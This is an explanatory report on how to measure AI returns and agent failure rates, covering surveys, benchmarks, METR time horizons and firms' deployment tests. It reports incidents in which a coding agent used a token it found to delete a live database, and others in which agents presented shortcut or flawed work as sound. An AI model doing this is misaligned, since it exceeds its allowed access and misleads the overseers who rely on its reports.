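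Workers had chosen whether to use chatbots, so the comparison assumes that users' and non-users' pay would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The records end in December 2024, before most firms had AI agents. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so the study has no result on profit. People who cite it as evidence that AI is unprofitable are claiming more than it shows.

Studies that match surveys to company accounts come closer to measuring returns. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, reports that one such study, by Aldasoro and co-authors, found that AI adoption raised output per worker by about 4 percent, mostly in large firms. The study covered European and American firms from 2019 to 2024. The 4 percent gain is more than ten times the 0.29 percent that executives reported, and still several times larger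 if the 0.29 percent is spread over AI users only. Executives may miss gains that show up in the accounts, or the estimated effect of AI may include advantages that adopters already had.

The review also covers a French study by Fontanelli and co-authors, who used 2019 data on predictive AI. They found that AI use made a firm's productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought the technology instead of developing it. An average gain can therefore hide more large gains and more large losses.

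### What firms do with their subscriptions

Spending records are less prone to exaggeration than survey answers. Ramp, an American company that provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, publishes an index of AI spending based on its customers' transactions. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) reports that 50.4 percent of businesses were paying for AI in March, compared with a government estimate of 18.9 percent. Ramp's figure was 35 percent a year earlier and 56.8 percent in its October 2026 update.

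Ramp's customers are not typical American firms. The index draws on more than 50,000 businesses that chose a fairly new financial technology company, and 80 percent of those with venture capital pay for AI, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). The index also misses free chatbots and AI features included in other software. It is more useful for tracking the trend in AI adoption than for measuring its level, although a change in Ramp's customers could affect the trend too.

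Cancellations come closer to a measure of failure. In February, Ramp (2026) reported that around 4 percent of businesses cancelled their OpenAI subscription or contract each month, with almost the same rate for Anthropic. At a constant 4 percent, 22 percent of customers would leave within six months and 39 percent within a year. The six-month figure falls between the 14.5 percent of AI users who told the Census Bureau they expected to stop and the 32 percent who either expected to stop or didn't know. The comparison is rough because a firm that drops one supplier may keep another, and many cancellations probably come from new customers trying the product out.

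Keeping a subscription suggests that somebody with a budget thinks the tool is worth its price, but a small benefit can be enough to justify that price. If a licence costs $30 a month and an employee costs the firm $40 an hour, the licence pays for itself by saving 45 minutes a month. A firm may therefore renew without seeing any effect on profit. It may also renew because it has an annual contract, because a manager doesn't want to admit a mistake, or because nobody remembered to cancel. A firm may also cancel a tool that works because it found a cheaper one.

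A forgotten subscription is less likely to explain how much a firm spends on AI. A bill that grows with use suggests that staff keep finding work for the tool. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* introduced a version of the index that tracks spending per employee. But high spending can also mean that a system costs more to run than planned, so measuring returns still requires a figure for what the firm gained.

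### Why gains on tasks may not raise profit

A support agent can become 14 percent more productive while the company's profit stays flat and its AI budget grows. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar gap, with large effects in experiments and modest ones in surveys and official records.

The best-supported explanation is that AI is still used for a small share of work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call its use "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, a nationally representative American survey, because fewer than half of workers use it within most occupations and tasks. In Yotzov and colleagues' data, American employees used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If it made them 25 percent more productive in those hours, total output would rise by 1.1 percent. That would be a worthwhile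 gain, but ordinary changes in sales would easily hide it.

The returns may also be delayed. Firms must train people and reorganise work before a new technology pays, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The new tasks and employer programmes in Denmark look like the early part of such a curve. The economist Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thought in March 2026 that revised American statistics were starting to show gains from AI. But *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) points out that flat productivity today also fits the view that the gains will stay modest. Supporters of the delay explanation can always ask for more time, so it needs a test. If it is right, firms that invested early in training and reorganisation should pull ahead of similar firms that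 didn't.

Some of the gain may go to people other than the owners. The Danish results make it unlikely that workers received much of it as pay, though some reported better work or more satisfaction. Customers may get lower prices or quicker service if competing firms all adopt the same tools. One would expect this in a competitive market, but none of these studies measured it.

Costs can also cancel out a real gain. In the study by Aldasoro and co-authors, output per worker rose through "capital deepening", meaning that firms had more equipment and software for each worker. If an insurer spends €2 million a year on systems that let its staff produce €2 million more, productivity rises but profit doesn't. The extra work of checking AI output, which Danish workers reported, can also offset gains, but it doesn't appear on any AI invoice.

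People can overestimate or underestimate the gains from AI. Workers in METR's first trial perceived a gain when there was a loss, while an executive who looks only at company-wide sales can easily miss a small gain. Better measurement would narrow the gap between workers' and executives' estimates, but measurement error can't account for the Danish result, which is based on payroll records.

### Which headline rates survive?

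| Headline claim | Evidence that bears on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of organisations get "zero return" | Gains for support agents; 89% of executives see no effect on sales per employee | Contradicted if it means no benefit at all; fits if it means no visible effect on the whole company |
| 95% of generative AI pilots fail | None of these sources counted pilots | Cannot be tested |
| 42% of companies abandon most AI projects; 46% of proofs of concept never reach production | 14.5% of AI users expected to stop within six months; about 4% cancel a given supplier each month | Compatible, but these data cover tools already in use |
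| 80%, 85% or 87% of projects fail | None of these sources counted projects | Cannot be tested |
| Over 40% of AI agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027 | None of these sources followed agent projects | Cannot be tested yet |

The data most strongly challenge the wording "zero return". One company's measured gain can't refute a claim about 95 percent of firms. The Danish survey is stronger evidence against that wording because respondents commonly reported time savings, though these didn't show up in pay or hours.

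These data are also hard to reconcile with the optimistic surveys. Korst and Puntoni found that 74 percent reported a positive return, while 91 percent of American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect on sales per employee. Larger firms do seem to gain more, and Korst and Puntoni's question was easier to answer positively. But a company can truthfully give both answers only if its return is too small to show up in its sales, or if the time it saved has not yet changed sales or staffing.

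## What does an AI agent's failure rate on a benchmark say about work in a company?

Surveys and company accounts can take years to show the effect of a new tool. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, can give results within weeks of a model's release. In 2025, the press took a new headline failure rate from benchmarks, reporting that AI agents fail about 70 percent of office tasks.

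### The 70 percent and its source

The number matches the result on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that simulates a small software company. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark built on the same simulation, agents work in ordinary programs for project management, code, chat and file sharing. Language models play the other employees, and an agent may have to get information from them to finish a task. A script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit for unfinished work.

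Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, tested agents running on commercial models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best agent completed 30 percent of the tasks without help, so its failure rate was 70 percent, which includes partly completed tasks. For example, if an agent collected the right figures but never sent them to the colleague who had asked for them, it would earn partial credit, but the task would still count as a failure. Xu and colleagues concluded that agents could already do a good portion of the simpler tasks but not the long, difficult ones.

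*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, gave similar numbers. Leading agents succeeded on about 58 percent of customer-management tasks when a single message contained the whole request, and on about 35 percent when they had to get the details through a conversation. The best agents passed 83 percent of the single-message tasks that involved carrying out a set workflow. The failure rate on this benchmark is therefore about 17, 42 or 65 percent, depending on the kind of task.

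The agents in Salesforce's test also did little to protect confidential information. Telling them to protect it helped, but often made them worse at the task. A success rate alone doesn't measure this problem, which would probably matter more to a company's lawyers than the success rate.

TheAgentCompany's scores came from models that are now roughly two years old, and Salesforce's from models at least eighteen months old. There don't seem to be published scores on either benchmark for 2026 models, so it's unclear what the 70 percent figure would be today.

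### A benchmark with newer results

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a benchmark failure rate can become outdated. The benchmark (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good.

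The best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025, or 6 of 240. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the update to July and gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5. Stronger models have come out since.

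Some of the increase came from how the researchers ran the agents. In the newer tests, agents could operate programs with a graphical interface and work for up to 24 hours on each project, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate "critic" agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it, which the researchers found improved results. Two firms that use the same model can therefore have quite different failure rates.

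The choice of judge had a larger effect. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its average pass rate matched that of the human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators had passed 6.25 percent and 8.33 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did.

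In one architecture project, the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking one, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was crude and untextured. Only a judge that opened the 3D file would notice. A company that uses one AI system to check another's work should expect the same problem.

Fable 5's score of 15.8 percent can easily be reported as AI failing 84 percent of freelance work, which would fairly describe a strict test. According to the Center for AI Safety, a client would have rejected even the three pieces by Fable 5 that the Center chose as examples.

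### The same work, graded two ways

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

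Epoch scored each piece of work by the share of items it met on the rubric Epoch would apply to an employee. The two leading models averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that "A 65% score is still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces if a person had submitted it. They added that the models may have met the easier items, so 65 percent doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job.

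In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output length limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A report like this could meet most items on a checklist, including a clear question, a working experiment and readable charts, and still be wrong about its main result.

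In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. A journalist could truthfully report from these results that the best model failed every task or that it met four-fifths of the standard. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center, so they would have passed that task under a lower standard.

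Neither score is enough for a firm to choose a tool. Suppose two agents each do ten tasks with ten requirements apiece:

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 8 on every task | 10 on five tasks, 5 on the other five |
| Average score | 80% | 75% |
| Tasks that need no correction | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Agent E has the better average, but someone has to fix everything it does. Agent F completes half the tasks, and a firm that knows which half can stop doing them by hand. If the firm doesn't know which half, F's work needs as much checking as E's.

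Hong and colleagues also removed basic chart-making from Epoch's test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible in a test of what AI can't yet do, but it means that a failure rate of 100 percent applies only to the remaining work.

### Time horizons

METR, whose trials with software developers had such different results in 2025 and 2026, measures an agent by its time horizon. This is the length of task that the agent completes in half of its attempts, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The agent's own working time is usually several times shorter.

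METR describes the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The curve has the form

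P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

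The speed of the increase is better established than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. People differ a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as that variation would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

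A 50 percent success threshold is convenient for comparing models, but whether an agent is worth using at work also depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a job takes an employee 27 hours and an agent gets it right half the time. If a colleague can check the result in 3 hours, and the employee starts from scratch whenever the agent fails, the job takes 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours of human time on average. If checking takes 15 hours, the average is 28.5 hours, which is longer than doing the job without the agent. In general, an agent saves time only if checking takes less time than the length of the job multiplied by the agent's chance of success. This assumes that the checker finds every failure. If an insurer sent an agent's letters to customers unread, a 50 percent success rate would mean that half of the letters were wrong.

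For work that nobody checks, a firm needs a much higher threshold, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the threshold rises. Suppose the curve is steep enough that an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent horizon one-fifth as long. The formula then gives:

| Success rate the firm requires | Longest task that meets it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
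| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The curve's steepness is invented, and the last row of the table is the least trustworthy. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so the smooth curve fits badly in the range where the strictest thresholds fall.

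METR expects horizons at stricter thresholds to grow about as fast as the 50 percent horizon. If they do, and the 50 percent horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an 8-minute horizon would reach 27 hours in a little over two years.

### Average success and reliability

An average score also conceals how an agent's failures are spread. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when the same or similar work comes up again. Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 80 percent and a firm gives it each of 100 tasks eight times. The average fits two very different agents:

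| | Every task is equally risky | Some tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Each attempt has an 80% chance of success | 80 tasks always succeed, 20 always fail |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks that succeed all eight times | 17 (0.8⁸ = 17%) | 80 |

If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on average, the share of tasks it completes eight times out of eight must lie between 17 and 80 percent. Researchers call this measure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task.

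In data published by METR, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50 percent, and it has about a 33 percent chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row. That chance would be 0.4 percent if the agent were equally likely to fail on every task. This agent was therefore much more consistent than its average suggests, but the same may not be true of newer agents or other kinds of work, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and nearly all the tasks were technical.

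A firm would usually prefer an agent whose failures are consistent. The insurer could find out in a week of testing that an agent always mishandles letters about flood damage, and give those letters to people. If the agent instead failed on a random fifth of letters, the insurer would have to check them all. But random failures do less harm when work is easy to repeat and check, because a second attempt may succeed.

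*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The researchers took the parts from fields such as safety engineering, where a failure can be catastrophic. For the insurer, the four would mean the following:

- **Consistency:** the same claim, submitted twice, gets the same reply.
- **Robustness:** the agent still copes when a customer writes in broken English or the claims database is slow.
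- **Predictability:** the agent recognises the claims it is likely to get wrong and passes them to a person.
- **Safety:** when the agent makes a mistake, the result is an awkward sentence and not a payment of €50,000 to the wrong account.

The paper concludes that a more capable model isn't automatically a more reliable one, so firms and researchers have to test the two separately.

Agents' predictability looks like a weak point in the other tests. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work, so it added the critic. Epoch's researchers found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that overrates its work won't hand many of its mistakes to a colleague to fix.

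### Do errors compound?

People often argue that agents can't do long tasks because small errors add up. If each step of a 20-step task has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. For 50 steps, it is 8 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every error is fatal and that the agent never notices one. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. If the agent catches and repairs four errors out of five, only 1 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. The result depends heavily on the share of errors that the agent repairs:

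| Errors caught and repaired | Lasting errors per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Half | 2.5% | 60% |
| Four in five | 1% | 82% |
| 19 in 20 | 0.25% | 95% |

The argument also treats errors as independent. In practice, one misunderstanding often causes several errors. For example, an agent that misreads a date may get every later calculation wrong. If errors come in groups of four, an error rate of 5 percent per step leaves about 78 percent of 20-step tasks free of errors, even without repairs.

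Time horizons are strong evidence against a fixed error rate of 5 percent per step. An agent that completes half of its 27-hour tasks may take hundreds of steps on each. To succeed half the time on a 1,000-step task, an agent can leave a lasting error in no more than about 0.07 percent of steps. These agents either make very few serious mistakes or, more likely, repair most of them.

In the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed for the project. If errors simply accumulated, agents should do worse on longer projects. Agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours.

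Still, the argument is right about work where mistakes can't be undone or don't show. An agent can't take back a confidential file it has emailed to a customer, and it gets no error message when it misreads a contract. The drop from 58 to 35 percent in Salesforce's benchmark suggests that conversations are risky too, because agents had to get facts from another party and couldn't check them by running a program.

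### What benchmarks leave out, and where they are harder than work

Most differences between a benchmark and a job make the job harder. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work because each has complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Work in a company also depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and dealing with other people. When METR had agents' work judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests, the agents performed substantially worse.

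The gap is widest where success is hard to define. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but there is no correct answer when a manager chooses which project to fund.

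Office work also involves a lot of clicking through programs, which AI models were bad at for a long time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. Models have since improved a great deal. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy game it had to play by clicking on the screen.

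In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares METR-style time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch's index, so the ratios compare an extrapolation with two companies' internal figures. The direction is probably right, and METR would also expect a gap, but the size could easily be off by a factor of several.

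Some differences make benchmarks harder than work in a company. Epoch's models had one attempt and could not ask anyone questions, whereas an employee can correct an agent's first draft and ask for another. METR compares its agents with a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, but a company can give an agent its files, templates and past decisions. The Remote Labor Index requires finished work as good as a professional's, but many firms would find a decent draft useful.

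Benchmarks also seldom show how often people would fail the same tasks. METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded, and when ErnestScribbler included failed attempts, the time horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. An agent that sends the figures to the wrong colleague a fifth of the time is no worse than the staff at that task if one in five employees would have made the same mistake.

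The largest difference between a benchmark and a company is that a company can choose its tasks. Fable 5's 15.8 percent is an average over everything from jewellery design to advertising videos, and no firm buys an agent to do all of that. An insurer that only wants letters drafted needs the success rate for letters, which could be far above or below the average. Even with a very good rate, the project may not last, because a firm may stop using an agent that works if it costs too much, as in Gartner's forecast of cancelled agent projects.

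## How can a firm estimate the risk of its own deployment?

Even firms that already run AI agents seldom know how often the agents fail. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users and surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of 306 survey responses, they analysed the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring, or A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system by giving them to different users. In the survey, only 39 percent compared their agent with the staff or software that would otherwise do the work.

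Teams made up for this by controlling agents closely. Sixty-eight percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. One agent investigated software faults and wrote reports, but only engineers could change the live system. In 52 percent of cases the main users were the company's own employees, who can often spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

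Practitioners called reliability their main obstacle. Thirty-eight percent ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top concern, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. Mistakes can take a long time to show. One team built an agent that helped clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, and learned of its errors only through lost money or delayed approvals. A newer model can also break a working agent, because developers write the instructions around the old model's behaviour. For this reason, one team kept old models running beside new ones.

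Every survey question was optional, so the percentages come from small groups. Sixty people answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about testing. Of those 31, about 23 relied on people to check the output, which is 74 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 57 to 86 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless quotes the 74 percent as a finding about 86 systems. The sample also leaves out agents that firms had already abandoned, so it shows how surviving agents work and can't give a failure rate.

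Developers' usage records cover far more activity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

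Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model made these classifications. Because the 0.8 percent is a share of actions, the share of tasks affected can be much higher. If an agent takes 50 actions per task and the irreversible ones occur at random, about a third of tasks include at least one.

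People overseeing an AI system can still miss its mistakes. In a controlled study described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either theory or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence about how people oversee these systems at work.

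### Two incidents and a missing denominator

In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, carried out deletions immediately.

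Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although Railway said the customer had all its data back.

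In the other case, Deloitte's Australian firm reviewed an IT system used in welfare compliance, and the Australian government published its 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report attributed a book to a colleague who had never written it. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) described other references to papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system. In a letter of apology from its Australian chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

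Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release that cites evidence to a Senate hearing. The department was still correcting the report the following February, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. A tally of Deloitte's AI-assisted reports made in July 2025 would have counted this one as a success.

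Such cases help a firm list what can go wrong. After reading them, an insurer that plans to use an agent for letters could ask what the agent's access would let it delete and whether it might cite a policy clause that doesn't exist. The cases don't show how likely either event is, because nobody counted the tasks Cursor finished without deleting anything, or the consultants' reports whose references were all real. A thousand incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand if there were a million runs, and one in a million if there were a billion.

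The numerator, the count of failures, is incomplete too. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts AI with American aviation, where the law requires accident reports. The database depends on press and research coverage, and its editors call its contents "public incidents". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Databases also define incidents differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, whereas the OECD's monitor puts events that could plausibly have caused harm in a separate category. It concludes that the counts are probably a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

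A firm can calculate the missing denominator for its own work. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that firms use their own audit data and logs of failures caught in time.

### Setting up a test

The insurer should define failure and estimate the cost of each kind before it tests the agent. An unclear sentence might lead a customer to phone, which costs $5 of staff time. A letter that accepts a claim the policy excludes might cost $50,000. If managers see the results before they set these definitions and costs, they may decide that the agent's mistakes were not serious.

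Then the insurer needs a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. "All AI projects" is too broad, and "letters about burst pipes in March" probably has too few cases. Last year's replies to claimants would be a reasonable choice, sorted by type of claim, since the agent may do well on car accidents and badly on floods. The insurer should draw the test letters at random within each type, because the team may pick easy ones if it chooses them itself.

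For a few weeks, a firm can have its agent draft replies to a sample of the letters that staff answer as usual, to compare their error rates. The firm sends only the staff's replies, and graders mark both sets without knowing who wrote which. Reliably distinguishing a 2 percent error rate from a 3 percent rate takes about 3,800 replies from each, so a smaller test can usually show only that the agent is much better, much worse or roughly similar.

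A firm should record every run, including those that a person corrected. Suppose the agent later drafts 500 letters for handlers to check. Twelve contain a serious mistake, and the handlers catch 11 of them. The failure rate is 0.2 percent with checking and 2.4 percent without it. A manager who sees only the 0.2 percent may conclude that the checking is unnecessary.

How much checking a firm needs also depends on how easy the agent's mistakes are to find. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and the least confident verdicts went to a clinician. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To reach a combined reliability of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it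 for 29.6 percent. The review was hypothetical, because the researchers assumed the clinicians' success rate instead of measuring it.

Their formula for combined reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where *c* is the share of cases the firm accepts without review, *a* is the success rate among those, and *h* is the success rate of the cases that people review. Suppose the insurer's agent gets 80 percent of letters right, and reviewed letters come out right 98 percent of the time. If the agent's confidence is informative enough that the most confident 60 percent of letters are 95 percent right, combined reliability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.98, or 96 percent. If its confidence is no better than guesswork, the accepted letters are only 80 percent right, and staff would have to review 90 percent of all letters to reach the same result.

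Chatrath and colleagues set the review rule on one group of cases and tested it on another. The separate test matters because repeated tuning on the same cases can make a system look more reliable than it is. If 20 versions of an agent are all truly 90 percent reliable and the insurer tries each on 100 letters, the best one will score about 95 if their errors are independent. It would probably score around 90 on a fresh sample. After a change of model, instructions or claim form, the insurer can use its old test letters to check whether something has broken, but it needs new letters to estimate the new failure rate.

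### What a run of clean results can show

Suppose the agent drafts 300 letters and the graders find no serious mistake. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because at that rate the chance of 300 clean letters in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To find the limit for any number of runs *n*, we look for the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would have a 5 percent chance:

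(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure, and gave it for samples of more than 30. The limits are higher if the test does find failures:

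| Runs | Limit with no failures | Limit with one failure | Limit with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

A limit of 0.1 percent therefore takes 3,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes of grading per letter, that is 500 hours of work, which may be worthwhile for a tool that will write 50,000 letters a year but isn't for one that will write 400.

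The limit is a pessimistic figure, not a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism grows when a firm combines several limits. If the insurer tests the agent separately on reading the claim, finding the policy clause and writing the reply, with 300 clean runs of each, the three limits add up to 3 percent, whereas 300 clean tests of whole letters give a limit of 1 percent.

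### Rare mistakes that cost a lot

The expected cost of a mistake is its probability multiplied by its price. For the insurer's two kinds of mistake, with invented probabilities, it works out as follows:

| | Unclear sentence | Wrongly accepted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per letter | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of one mistake | $5 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost per letter | 5 cents | $5 |
| Expected cost of 50,000 letters a year | $2,500 | $250,000 |
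| Chance that 300 test runs include none | 5% | 97% |

If the agent saves $3 of staff time on each letter, a test of 300 letters would almost certainly show a gain of about $2.95 a letter. With the rare mistake included, the true result would be a loss of $2.05 a letter. The average is as misleading here as it was for large IT projects, where a few extreme overruns caused most of the damage.

The insurer can't solve this by testing alone, because it would need 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the expensive mistake even once. Using the 3/n limit as the unknown probability doesn't work either. After 300 clean runs, it gives 1 percent of $50,000, or $500 a letter, which would rule out almost any tool. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that upper limits can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and advises that "it is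 better to be candid than conservative".

Limiting the damage from mistakes usually costs less than measuring how likely they are. Suppose 5 percent of letters accept a large claim, and a handler on $40 an hour spends five minutes checking each of those. That adds 17 cents to the average letter. If handlers catch nine in ten of the wrong acceptances, the expected cost of those mistakes falls from $5 to 50 cents, and the agent is worth using again. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly makes a mistaken deletion much less damaging, though no less likely.

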